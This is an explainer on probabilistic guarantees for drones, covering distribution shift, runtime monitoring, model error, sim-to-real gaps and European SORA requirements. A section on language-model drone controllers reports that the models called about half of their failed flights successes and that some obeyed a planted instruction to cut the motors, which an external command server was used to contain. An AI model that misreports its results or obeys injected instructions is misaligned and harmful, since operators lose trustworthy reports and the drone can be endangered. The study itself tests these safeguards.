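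If A is the set of days on which the drone passes, its probability can fall by at most d, so a lower bound η on the satisfaction probability becomes η − d. For d = 0.1, a bound of 0.906 becomes 0.806, or 294 days a year instead of 330. The satisfaction probability falls by the full d only if the shift replaces passing days with failing ones. If the drone fails only in storms, the shift in the example above lowers that probability by 0.05. An upper bound on the violation risk can also rise by d, from 0.027 to 0.127 for the drone of Schnitzer and colleagues. Higher confidence does not help, because it concerns only the chance that the sample drawn from P was unrepresentative.

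An engineer cannot estimate d from the original samples, because they all come from P and would be the same whatever Q was. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), which deals with electric vehicles used as an energy store, notes that provable guarantees are extremely hard to give without assuming some connection between the two distributions. The engineer has to get d from another source, such as the differences between past years, or collect new data.

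### A small change of speed in a simulated swarm

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies such a correction to simulated drones flying among 14 obstacles. The program observes the first 50 time steps of a flight, and a neural network predicts the rest, up to step 120. The program uses the prediction to compute how clearly one drone will avoid the obstacles and the ground and reach its goal, then subtracts a margin for prediction error.

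The margin comes from the errors in 500 earlier flights. If nothing has changed, the 401st smallest error is large enough for a new flight with probability 0.8. To keep that probability after a shift of d, the program has to aim for 0.8 + d:

| Shift d | Error used as the margin, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 401st smallest |
| 0.05 | 426th |
| 0.1 | 451st |
| 0.172 | 487th |
| 0.2 or more | none is large enough |

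The guarantee becomes empty once d reaches the permitted failure probability, which is 0.2 here. If the requirement permitted one failure in 1,000 flights, d would have to stay below 0.001.

In the experiment, the drones' reference speed was 6 in the earlier flights and 5.9 in the new ones. This change of less than 2% shifted the distribution of prediction errors by an estimated 0.172. The team repeated the test 50 times, each time with 100 new flights, and measured the share of flights for which the corrected margin was large enough. Across the repetitions, these shares were centred above 0.8. In a second test, where the drone also had to stay in contact with an observer on the ground, the uncorrected margin was too small too often.

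Zhao and colleagues estimated the 0.172 from 500 flights at the new speed to validate their method. An engineer with those flights could calculate the margin directly and would not need d. The team suggests treating d in practice as a setting that makes the program more cautious.

### Guarantees for every nearby distribution

Total variation distance does not measure how large a change is. Suppose 900 independent, normally distributed quantities describe the weather, and each one's average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. No single shift would matter much, but together they give a distance of 0.87, which lowers the bound from 0.906 to 0.04.

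The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far days have to change, on average, to turn P into Q. A distributionally robust guarantee holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the sampled one. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) derives such a guarantee for the region that a system's trajectories stay in. The method allows each sampled trajectory to deviate by some margin, and the guarantee weakens by a term that depends on the ratio of the chosen distance to this margin.

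A similar argument works for the long route from the earlier example. Suppose 90.6% of days would pass even if the risk per cell were 0.01 higher, and the weather in service changes this risk by 0.0005 on average. The change can then exceed 0.01 on at most 0.0005/0.01 = 5% of days, so at least 85.6% still pass. This requires a stricter check on each sampled day, which now passes only if its risk per cell is at most 0.0298 instead of 0.0398.

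The engineer still has to choose the distance. As *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) explains, the set of distributions must be large enough to contain the shifted one, but its worst case gets worse as the set grows. Robust satisficing, the paper's alternative, needs no such set, and its guarantee weakens by a multiple of the actual shift. The engineer therefore still needs to know the size of the shift to calculate the guarantee.

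Records from several sites can narrow down the weather distribution at the drone's site. If that distribution is within a known distance of the distributions at each of two other sites, it must lie where the two ranges overlap. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) builds guarantees from such overlaps and widens each range to allow for sampling error. A site with similar weather but few records and a site with less similar weather but many records can therefore both be useful, provided that someone can justify the distances.

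A flight controller can also help keep the shift small. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, use an adaptive controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Under assumptions about the disturbances, this keeps the distribution of the drone's positions and speeds within a fixed Wasserstein distance of what it would be without them. They train the policy for the worst distribution within such a distance. They tested the method on a simulated drone and did not use model checking.

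### Testing whether conditions have changed

Nobody can check assumptions about a drone's surroundings until the drone is in them. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore combines verification before deployment with a monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the assumptions hold.

The simplest way to monitor a satisfaction bound is to repeat the original check on new days and count the failures. If the satisfaction probability has fallen from 0.906 to 0.806, roughly 100 independent days are enough to detect the fall with probability 0.9 and a 5% risk of a false alarm, but by then the drone has been flying in the new conditions for months.

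In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) tried to detect harmful shifts within a few flights of a real drone. They trained a neural network to avoid obstacles in 20,000 simulated environments and proved an upper bound on its average cost. The cost of a flight is 1 for a collision and falls to 0 if the drone keeps far enough from every obstacle. They then flew the drone ten times in each of several new settings. If there is no harmful shift, the probability that the average cost of n flights exceeds the bound by τ or more is at most exp(−2nτ²). The test raises an alarm when this value, calculated from the observed excess, is below 0.05.

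The test raised no alarm in still air, so the differences between the simulator and the real drone had done no detectable harm. With a fan blowing at up to about 5 metres per second, the evidence for an alarm grew with the wind speed, and the test raised one at the highest setting. The wind did not show in the depth images the drone used to navigate, so a detector relying on those images would have missed it. Narrower gaps between the obstacles did not produce enough evidence for an alarm.

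A test based on performance also rarely reacts to harmless changes. In simulation, the team rearranged the obstacles, which barely changed the average cost. Two common detectors that react to unfamiliar inputs raised false alarms in 100% and 98.6% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the team's methods.

But ten flights can reveal only a large deterioration, because τ must be at least 0.39. If the cost counted crashes and the proven bound were 0.15, six of the ten flights would have to crash before this formula raised an alarm, compared with four for an exact binomial test. In less clear cases the verdict is "unknown". Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future, so that the test could respond before a robot fails.

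*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) trains a separate program to predict collisions and tests it on a real drone. The paper proves upper limits on the rates of missed failures and false alarms. These limits come from sampled training environments, so a change in conditions can invalidate them along with the guarantee for the drone's control policy.

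### What a monitor can prove only after the flight

A drone may depend on several assumptions at once, for example about wind and sensor errors. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) use a separate monitor for each assumption and combine their outputs. They first verify the system without probabilities, using worst-case reachability, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach under the assumptions and checks that none is unsafe. During operation, each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds. If these probabilities are 0.95 for the wind and 0.9 for the sensors, and the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.855. The case studies were an underwater vehicle and a car on a hill, not a drone.

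If all the assumptions hold, the verification guarantees safety "retroactively", as Ruchkin and colleagues put it. Suppose the proof assumes that the wind stays below 8 metres per second. A reading of 6 shows that the wind is below the limit now, but it could exceed the limit a minute later, and the operator can confirm only after landing that it never did. During the flight, the monitor can give a probability that the guarantee applies, or show that it no longer does. The drone may still fly safely after an assumption fails, because the proof may have been cautious.

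One completed flight is weak evidence that a probabilistic model's risk estimates are right. If the model assumes a risk of 0.03 per cell, a safe flight is almost as likely when the true risk is 0.05. To tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way, an operator needs about 1,000 passes through such cells, or more than 250 flights along the long route in unchanged weather.

A monitor can also contain bugs. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and other vehicles, and a compiler translates them into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves that the C code behaves like the original monitor. The tool uncovered several errors, including a function that returned 1 instead of 0 when its input was zero. The proof does not show whether the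 monitor checks the right condition.

### Relearning during the mission

Flight data can also update the model. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), PRISM derives formulas for the mission requirements before the robot leaves, with eight transition probabilities left as unknowns. During the mission, the robot updates its estimates of these probabilities with Bayes' rule and inserts them into the formulas, so it doesn't have to solve the whole model again. The estimates from one mission become the starting point for the next. The data in the study came from PRISM's simulator.

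A long flight history can make such updates dangerously slow. Suppose gusts pushed drones off course in 30 of 1,000 earlier passes, and the wind then strengthens until the true probability is 0.10. If five of the next 50 passes have pushes, the combined estimate rises only to 35/1,050 ≈ 0.033. If every push on the long route causes a crash, the computed success probability is 0.87, which meets the 0.85 requirement, but the true value is 0.66. The 50 new passes alone would give the correct estimate of 0.10, but with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.22. A drone that detects such a change could land or switch to a more cautious policy from a portfolio.

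### Checking a parcel-delivery swarm every second

In *Successful Swarms*, Gu, Hunt and colleagues rebuild the PRISM model during the mission. Their simulated drones carry parcels from a hub to places in seven rings around it. At any moment, a program can read each drone's location, battery level and task from the simulator and create a new model. PRISM then computes the probability that the swarm completes all its deliveries. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, which uses rates of movement, battery drain and failure instead of probabilities per step.

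For a single delivery by one drone, the model has at most 113 states, so the team computed all the answers in advance. For five deliveries in the nearest ring, it has about 1,100 states with one drone and 270 million with four. An exact check with four drones took almost three days, and with five the computer ran out of memory. Statistical model checking took at most about a second for four drones, which is fast enough for an operator to check during the mission whether adding another drone would help. In 100 trials, its answer was always within 2% of the exact one.

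The new models use the drones' current state, but the failure and movement rates come from the simulator. If stronger wind doubled the real failure rate, the program would keep returning answers based on the old rate. Gu and colleagues suggest updating the rates during operation and testing on real drones as next steps.

### 140 flights outdoors

Verification during flight has worked outdoors, but with worst-case reachability instead of a probabilistic model. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) tested it on a swarm of eight small quadrotors. Every half second, each drone computes a box that should contain every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for GPS error, and radios it to the others. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers.

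To test the system, the team ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. Across 140 vehicle flights in six swarm deployments, the drones detected every forced collision, on average 3.2 seconds in advance, and avoided them all.

The radio was the weakest part, losing about 40% of messages. Phillips and colleagues calculate that at least one of five consecutive messages gets through with probability 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99. This assumes losses are independent, but radio interference can block several messages in a row.

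The five messages must also arrive in time. The last one leaves two seconds after the first, so with a look-ahead of four seconds, its delay can be at most two seconds. (The published formula obscures this limit because it adds the delay instead of subtracting it.) In the first phase of the tests, the longest delay for any drone was 0.97 seconds. In the second phase, the longest delay was above two seconds for seven of the eight drones and reached 2.8 seconds for one. An engineer who had relied on first-phase delays would have underestimated those in the second phase, even though the type of drone and radio was the same.

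The perfect detection record is also weaker evidence than the number of flights suggests. If all 140 attempts were independent, they would show with 95% confidence that the system detects at least 97.9% of such collisions. But drones in the same deployment share weather and radio conditions. If only the six deployments count as independent, that figure falls to 61%.

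## What happens when the model leaves out how the real drone behaves?

More flight data can correct the probabilities in a model, but it can't add one that the model leaves out, such as the chance that a gust continues into the next step. Sometimes an engineer notices a structural error like this because no parameter value fits the data, but many wrong models fit the data well.

### Gusts that last longer than one step

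Suppose a gust pushes a drone off course in 10% of steps. The drone can recover from one push but crashes after two in a row. If the steps are independent, it survives a 32-step flight with probability 0.75.

Now suppose that gusts tend to last. The probability of a gust is 0.7 after a step with a gust and 0.033 after a calm step. Gusts still occur in 10% of all steps, but the drone survives with probability 0.46. An engineer who measures only the fraction of steps with gusts gets 10% in both cases, however many steps the data contain.

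The turbulence benchmark of Badings and colleagues has a mismatch of this kind. Its gusts come from the Dryden model, which *Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2024) describes as a random process defined by its power spectrum, so the wind is similar from one moment to the next. But the theorem requires the wind at each step to be independent of the wind at other steps, an assumption the team calls "practically reasonable". Simulated flights can test this assumption only if their gusts carry over from step to step. If the simulator draws each gust separately from a list of samples, the test leaves out the same persistence that the model does.

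By collecting separate samples for each time step, the paper allows the noise distribution to depend on the time, but not on whether a gust is already blowing. The model needs an extra variable for the gust, much as the valley drone's model includes the weather and the general wind direction. Estimating 0.7 and 0.033 then requires data from consecutive steps, and the drone has to sense the gust. If it can't, the model becomes partially observable.

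### When "move one cell" is not what the drone does

A mission model assumes that the flight controller carries out each command as described. Ireland and colleagues list several ways their simulated search-and-retrieve drone is simpler than a real one. The drone weighs 1.51 kg and the objects weigh 0.4 kg, but picking one up does not change how the drone flies. A real drone of this weight would accelerate downward at about 2 m/s² after picking up an object if it kept the thrust it used to hover empty. The simulated flight controller also lacks integral action, which removes lasting errors, because the simulator has no disturbances that would make it necessary.

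The simulated camera has no delay, the position measurements have no error, and the rotors do not weaken as the battery runs down. The PRISM model takes its timings from simulations of the same drone, so it leaves out the same effects, and comparing the model with the simulator cannot reveal them.

The turbulence benchmark simplifies flight further. Its drone can accelerate immediately in any direction, whereas a real quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The Glasgow simulator includes tilt and limits it to 20 degrees, which caps sideways acceleration in level flight at about 3.6 m/s².

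Some of these errors are easy to fix once someone has measured them. If a headwind can make a one-second move take up to two seconds, the model can leave the duration open within those limits, as the Glasgow model does for gripping. The engineer then gets a wider range of results that better reflects the uncertainty.

### Failures that have no state of their own

A model checker can only find failures that the model includes. A real gripper might drop an object or jam. Ireland and colleagues modelled only drops, because a jammed gripper could hold an object permanently and make success impossible. In their model, the gripper fails with probability 0.05 per minute. If jams were as common, about 11% of average-length missions would include one.

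The simulated drone also detects every fault immediately. A real one might fly for some time with a failed rotor before switching to "Emergency land", and the model has no state for that period. Early simulations exposed events that the mission-level controller could not handle, so the team added modes such as "Reacquire target". They expect flight tests to reveal more gaps.

Faults can also be linked. The PRISM model gives the actuators the same 0.00018 chance of failing each second, whether the battery is full or nearly empty. On a real drone, low voltage, a heavy load and a strong gust may all strain the rotors at once.

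Coupling between failures matters most when one component backs up another. Suppose a drone has two position sensors, and each fails on 1% of flights. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on one flight in 10,000. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as radio interference, both fail on about 11 flights in 10,000. Testing each sensor separately would give 1% in either case, so it would not reveal the shared cause. An engineer can add the shared cause to a PRISM model as another random event, but only if they know about it.

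### How small errors add up

Even a model with the right structure will have slightly wrong probabilities. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved how far such errors can spread. They compare two Markov chains whose states can be paired so that paired states have the same labels and their next steps match up to an error ε. For any requirement that is decided within k steps, the two success probabilities then differ by at most

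1 − (1−ε)^k.

We can simulate both models side by side, coupling their random draws so that the two flights match as often as possible. If the models' next-step distributions differ by at most 0.01 in total variation from every state, flights that have matched so far also match in the next step with probability at least 0.99. They match for all 64 steps with probability at least 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53, so the mission probabilities can differ by at most about 0.47.

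| Steps | Error 0.001 per step | Error 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.039 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 900 | 0.59 | 0.9999 |

If the model gives a probability of 0.75 for a 64-step mission, the bound guarantees only 0.28. To keep the difference between these two values below 0.05, the error per step would have to be at most 0.0008.

The bound is tight, because some pairs of models reach it. Suppose a model contains no crashes, but the real drone has a 0.01 risk of crashing at every step. The model's success probability is 1, while the true one is 0.53. The bound is reached only if every error is in the same direction, every step is dangerous, and no mistake is recoverable.

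In most missions, the modelled and real success probabilities differ by less than that. If only ten of the 64 steps pass near an obstacle, and errors elsewhere only cause delays that do not affect the outcome, the difference is at most 0.10. Errors can also cancel out. If the model has a risk of 0.01 at every step, but the real risk is 0.02 in half of the steps and zero in the other half, the two success probabilities differ by only 0.002.

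A solver can usually give a tighter bound than the general formula by computing the worst case for the specific model. On the long route from the earlier example, an error of 0.01 could raise the risk in each cell from 0.03 to 0.04. The probability of success would then fall from 0.885 to 0.849, just below the required 0.85.

Such errors are also hard to notice in flight. Bian and Abate show that an ideal observer who sees one flight and must guess which of two equally likely models produced it is right with probability ½ plus half the total variation distance between the models' distributions over flights. At a distance of 0.47, this probability is only 0.74.

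*Comparing Labeled Markov Chains* (2025) uses the same bound for a distance that gives later steps less weight. If each step counts half as much as the one before, an error of 0.01 per step gives a distance of at most 0.02, even for endless missions. But this small distance would be misleading for a drone, because a crash in step 60 is as bad as one in step 2.

The bound is useful only if the model's error is small in every real situation, not just on average. In the example of persistent gusts above, the model's probability of 0.1 is exactly right on average, but the true probability after a gust is 0.7. The error in that situation is 0.6, which makes the bound for a 32-step flight practically 1.

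### Putting a neural network's mistakes into the model

Many drones navigate with a camera and a neural network that sometimes estimates the aircraft's position incorrectly. The policy then chooses the action that would be right if the estimate were correct. A mission model can include these errors by representing both the true state and the network's estimate of it.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its neural network, TaxiNet, estimates from a picture how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is heading. The team did not try to model the camera or the network's inner workings. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it was right. For the heading, the shares were:

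| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

Each row becomes one line of PRISM code. The first, with 0 for straight, 1 for left and 2 for right, is:

```
[] he=0 -> 0.675:(he_est'=0) + 0.304:(he_est'=1) + 0.021:(he_est'=2);
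```

In each step, the model draws an estimate of position and heading, the controller chooses a turn based on that estimate, and the aircraft moves according to its true state. The controller uses only the latest estimate, so the system is an ordinary Markov chain. Finding the best way to combine successive estimates would require a partially observable MDP.

The team asked how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway, which means straying more than 8 metres from the centre line, or to turn by more than 35 degrees. Solving the model in their published code over 30 steps gives probabilities of about 0.21 and 0.25. These values are high partly because the model is coarse, with only five positions and three headings, so a few wrong turns are enough to leave the taxiway.

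The team then added a check that rejects an image if the values inside the network match patterns linked to large errors. About 82% of the images passed, and on those the network estimated the heading correctly 76% of the time, up from 70%. In PRISM, the check lowered the probability of both kinds of failure. A follow-up on the same network, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), adds a safety monitor for the network's estimates to the PRISM model.

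The error rates are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to compute confidence intervals for the results, but it could handle only four steps within two hours. It also left out mistakes that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never mistook "left" for "right" in 2,101 images, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%.

### Mistakes that depend on the scene

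The method assumes that each image is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. But two images taken a second apart show almost the same scene, so if the network makes an error on the first, it is likely to make the same error on the second.

When the aircraft was slightly right of the centre line, the network placed it on the line in 33.9% of images. The model treats these mistakes as independent, so five in a row have a probability of 0.0045. If the mistakes all came from shadows that cover the taxiway on a third of days, and the network made the same mistake on every image on those days, the probability would be about 0.33.

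The check on images has the same weakness. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of failures in a row (ten in the published code). If failures are independent, the probability of giving up is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. If the same scenes always fail, it is 0.179. The team concluded from the very low probability of giving up that the mechanism works well, but that conclusion depends on failures being independent.

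An engineer could add the type of scene to the state and measure separate error rates for sun, cloud and rain. This spreads the same images over more rows, so each estimate is less precise. It also helps only with scenes that somebody thought to include. Păsăreanu and colleagues call dropping the two assumptions a challenging but important task for future research.

### Language models as mission-level controllers

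In some recent drones, a large language model turns plain-English requests into commands for the flight controller. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, tested this in 1,010 simulated flights and 27 real ones inside netted cages. In simulation, eight of eleven language models had a pass rate of at least 90% on six routine missions with the common autopilot ArduPilot, and seven did with PX4, the other common autopilot tested.

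The commands often did not do what a mission model would assume. When asked to hover the drone for about ten seconds, the language models came within two seconds of that time in only 26 of 110 trials. They also reported 62 of 124 failed flights as successes, so their reports would be poor data for estimating probabilities.

Ramos Silva and Burke therefore treat the language model as untrusted and check every command on a separate server. In 110 trials, they ordered the drone to fly to a point outside its permitted zone. The language models declined in 48 trials, and the server blocked the command in the other 62. Asking the language model to confirm dangerous commands worked less well, because some models that had followed a planted instruction to cut the motors also returned the confirmation code.

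The team tested these checks but did not formally verify them. If the 62 trials were independent, they show with 95% confidence that the server blocks at least 95% of such commands. The geofence is also two-dimensional, and commands from other programs bypass the server.

The server's check on commands is easier to describe to a model checker than the language model, whose behaviour may change with a new version or an unexpected sentence in its input. The formal model could allow any command the server accepts, and the model checker could then compute the worst case. This could show that the drone stays safe but not that it completes its mission, because the worst case includes a language model that never gives a useful command.

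### Measuring the gap between simulator and hardware

Comparing a model with a real drone can also show what the model leaves out. *E2E-Fly* (2026), which presents a system for training neural networks to fly quadrotors, names differences in dynamics, delays and sensor noise as the main causes of the gap between simulator and aircraft. The system combines measurements of the real drone and its delays with random changes to the simulator during training. Such training makes a policy more robust but does not by itself put a bound on the remaining gap.

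*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) includes the gap in the verification:

1. Measure how far the robot's motion differs from the simulator's.
2. Add random disturbances of up to that size to the simulator.
3. Simulate N runs and record the lowest safety value, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle.

The confidence is 1 − (1−ε)^N that a new run in this widened simulator has probability 1−ε of being at least as safe as the worst of the N runs. For 300 runs and ε = 0.01, the confidence is 95% and the probability is 99%. The team then tried the verified controllers on the Robotarium, a shared laboratory of small wheeled robots, and on a four-legged robot, and all the hardware demonstrations succeeded.

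The formula covers the widened simulator, and the paper says only that the hardware "should likely" behave safely too. One reason for caution is that the simulator draws a new disturbance at every step. Without correction, random errors of up to 1 cm per step typically add up to about 5 cm after 64 steps. A drone heavier than its model may instead be off by 1 cm in the same direction at every step, which adds up to 64 cm.

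The limit on the gap must also hold for the whole flight. If the gap in a single step stays within a limit with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, the probability that it does so for all 64 steps of a flight is only 0.53. Comparing whole flights avoids this problem. If an engineer flies a drone 59 times and records the largest gap in each flight, then with 95% confidence, the gap in a new flight will stay within the largest of these 59 values with probability at least 0.95. The flights must be independent, and the result holds only for the same policy in the same range of conditions, because another policy may take the drone into manoeuvres that the 59 flights never included.

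### A gap that depends on what the robot is doing

If a drone is easy to predict when hovering but not in sharp turns, a single limit on the gap is too cautious for hovering. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) instead computes a limit that depends on the robot's state and the command. It measures the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random noise, without using hardware.

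The noise mattered. The team took a controller from an earlier method that assumed a simulator without randomness and ran it 1,000 times from the same starting place on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot collided with an obstacle in 44 of those runs.

The new method covers the possible states with a grid of sample points. At each point, it tries every command many times and compares the simulator's average next state with the model's prediction. It then fits a function that lies above all the measured differences and adds two margins, one for sampling error and one for states between the grid points. The second margin requires a limit on how quickly the behaviour can change between nearby states.

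The sampling margin comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only an upper limit on the variance. If the simulated position has a standard deviation of about 1 cm, 1,000 runs at each point give an average within 0.5 cm of the true one with probability at least 0.996. The published proof applies the inequality to one state and command at a time, but the controller relies on the margin wherever the robot goes. With 10,000 combinations of grid point and command, keeping the same confidence for all of them together would take 10,000 times as many runs for each one. Hoeffding's inequality would require far fewer runs if the noise has a known maximum.

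The function also bounds only the gap to the simulator's average behaviour. A single noisy run can deviate further, so a controller needs an extra allowance for noise.

Sangeerth and colleagues tested their method on a simulated TurtleBot and a simulated pendulum, and they assume that the simulator is close to reality. Anyone applying the result to a real drone would still have to measure the gap between the simulator and the aircraft, with the load it will carry and in the wind it will fly in.

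## How do these guarantees compare with what aviation safety requires?

Published drone studies typically prove that a mission succeeds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Aviation authorities deal with much rarer events and count them per flight hour instead of per mission. In the European Union, for example, the target for drones is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

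### The European risk assessment

This target is part of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for drone flights that are too risky for the EU's basic rules but do not need full aircraft certification. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed SORA, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 in September 2025. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) also gives targets for mid-air collisions of fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly watch out for each other, and fewer than one per billion flight hours where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

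The operator rates the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and the air risk from how often the drone would meet manned aircraft. Together, the two ratings give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level). The higher the level, the less often the operator is allowed to lose control.

At SAIL IV, the limit is one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours. That rate meets the target of one death per million hours if at most one loss in 100 kills someone. A loss over a denser population is more likely to kill, so the limit has to be lower. In one of EASA's examples, an operator flies over up to 500 people per square kilometre at SAIL II and up to 5,000 at SAIL III.

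The last column of the table comes from EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

| SAIL | Limit on losses of control per flight hour | Same limit as a success probability for a 15-minute flight | Failure-free test hours needed | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10⁻¹ | 0.975 | 30 | mostly declarations |
| II | 10⁻² | 0.9975 | 300 | mostly declarations |
| III | 10⁻³ | 0.99975 | 3,000 | mostly declarations |
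| IV | 10⁻⁴ | 0.999975 | 30,000 | verification report from EASA |
| V | 10⁻⁵ | 0.9999975 | 300,000 | type certificate |
| VI | 10⁻⁶ | 0.99999975 | 3,000,000 | type certificate |

EASA states the limits for SAIL IV to VI and the test hours for SAIL I to III. The other limits and test hours follow from these by the calculation below.

Operators show that they meet up to 17 safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance, crew training, radio links and weather limits. They do not normally have to prove the rates, and EASA describes the SAIL as "not quantitative".

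### Mission failures are not the same as accidents

The valley drone of Badings and colleagues only had to succeed with probability 0.9, which is below even the 0.975 for SAIL I. The two probabilities refer to different events, though, since a drone that hits a rock face in an empty valley fails its mission without hurting anyone.

In the Glasgow model of Hoffmann and colleagues, most failures were missed objects, which do not endanger the public. The probability of an emergency landing was about 0.06 per mission. Missions lasted at most 15 minutes, so this is a rate of at least 0.24 per hour. If every emergency landing counted as a loss of control, the drone would exceed the SAIL I limit.

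The low success probabilities also come partly from how researchers set up their problems. Those studying PIXIEL's drone shows deliberately made accidents frequent in their model, and the actuators in the Glasgow model fail about 0.65 times per flight hour. With much lower failure rates as inputs, the same tools could return a success probability of 0.999999, but evidence for such rates is hard to find.

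### Three million hours without a failure

With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. This follows from the earlier formula for sampled days that all pass, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The same rule applies to flight hours, so 3,000 hours without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about one per 1,000 hours.

EASA uses this rule to set the minimum test hours for SAIL I to III and considers such testing infeasible from SAIL IV upwards. Showing that a drone meets the SAIL VI limit would take about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years for one drone flying without a break. A thousand drones flying eight hours a day would need just over a year.

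EASA also asks that those hours of testing cover the full range of intended conditions, including the extremes, and follow the operating procedures used in service. If the drone's configuration differs from the tested one, the designer must confirm that the tests still apply.

To have a good chance of passing, a drone must be much safer than the limit. A drone at the limit, which fails once per 1,000 hours on average, has only a 5% chance of flying 3,000 hours without a failure. One that fails once per 10,000 hours has a 74% chance. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 hours instead of 3,000.

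Sampled weather conditions are much faster to check. At the speed that Badings and colleagues reported, Storm could check 3 million sampled days in about four days. If they all passed, the engineer could say with 95% confidence that at most one day in a million fails, but only for weather drawn from the distribution programmed into the computer.

### Multiplying failure rates

A model can support a much lower failure rate than testing alone if an accident requires several failures together. In a flyaway, for example, a drone leaves its permitted volume and keeps flying because the system that should end the flight also fails. DCRO, a Dutch association of drone operators, gives the JARUS assumptions for the lowest level of containment in *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025). The drone leaves its volume with probability 10⁻³, and the termination system fails with probability 10⁻¹. Multiplying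 them gives a flyaway probability of 10⁻⁴.

If these figures are per flight hour, testing the flyaway rate directly would take about 30,000 hours without a flyaway. Testing the two parts separately would take 3,000 hours in which the drone never leaves its volume and about 30 successful trials of the termination system. Each of these two separate bounds has 95% confidence, so both are correct with at least 90% confidence.

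PRISM can do the same kind of multiplication for thousands of states and many routes to an accident. At such low rates, the solver's error also matters. An error of 10⁻⁶ is negligible for a probability of 0.9, but for a one-hour flight it is as large as the SAIL VI limit.

The saving in test hours depends on the two failures being independent. The 30 trials tested the termination system while the rest of the drone was working, but in service it has to act after something has gone wrong. As with the two position sensors in the earlier example, a shared cause can make both parts fail together far more often than the product of their separate failure probabilities.

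If the termination system fails only once in 1,000 uses, the calculated flyaway rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. If just 1% of the exits come from power failures that also disable the termination system, the rate rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Such a double failure would happen about once in 100,000 hours, so 3,000 hours of testing would have a 97% chance of missing it.

EASA handles this partly through design rules. At medium and high containment, no single failure may take the drone outside the safety buffer around its permitted volume. A termination system independent of the rest of the drone is one way to meet this rule.

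The rates can also be wrong. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reports that DCRO found about one flyaway per million flight hours, not the one per 10,000 that JARUS assumes. The drone manufacturer DJI supported this with its own data, including 5.4 million flights of one product. DCRO and DJI would both benefit from looser rules, and the data may not apply to other drones. Model checking cannot show which rate is right, and a hundredfold error in an input rate can produce a hundredfold error in the result.

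### Where a formal proof could count

To meet EASA's rules for low and medium containment, a designer can show either that no probable single failure would take the drone out of its permitted volume or that the drone leaves that volume less than once per 1,000 flight hours. A probabilistic model built in PRISM could support the second claim. However, EASA accepts a simple written justification with diagrams for the first, so many designers would have little reason to build a model.

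For several other objectives, EASA accepts testing, analysis, simulation, inspection, design review or operational experience. A formal proof would presumably count as analysis. Anyone who relies on simulation must justify that it represents the real environment, and an authority would probably ask the same of a PRISM model.

EASA's requirements for system safety, test hours and containment do not mention formal proofs, model checking or machine learning, but they refer to "novel or complex features" that the designer has little experience with, and a neural network could be one. At SAIL II, such a feature requires a short written justification.

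At SAIL V and VI, software whose errors could contribute to a serious accident must follow an industry standard or other method that EASA considers adequate. The usual standard for airliners is DO-178C (2011). It grades software from A to E by how serious the effects of a failure would be, and it requires evidence about requirements, code and tests, but not a failure probability.

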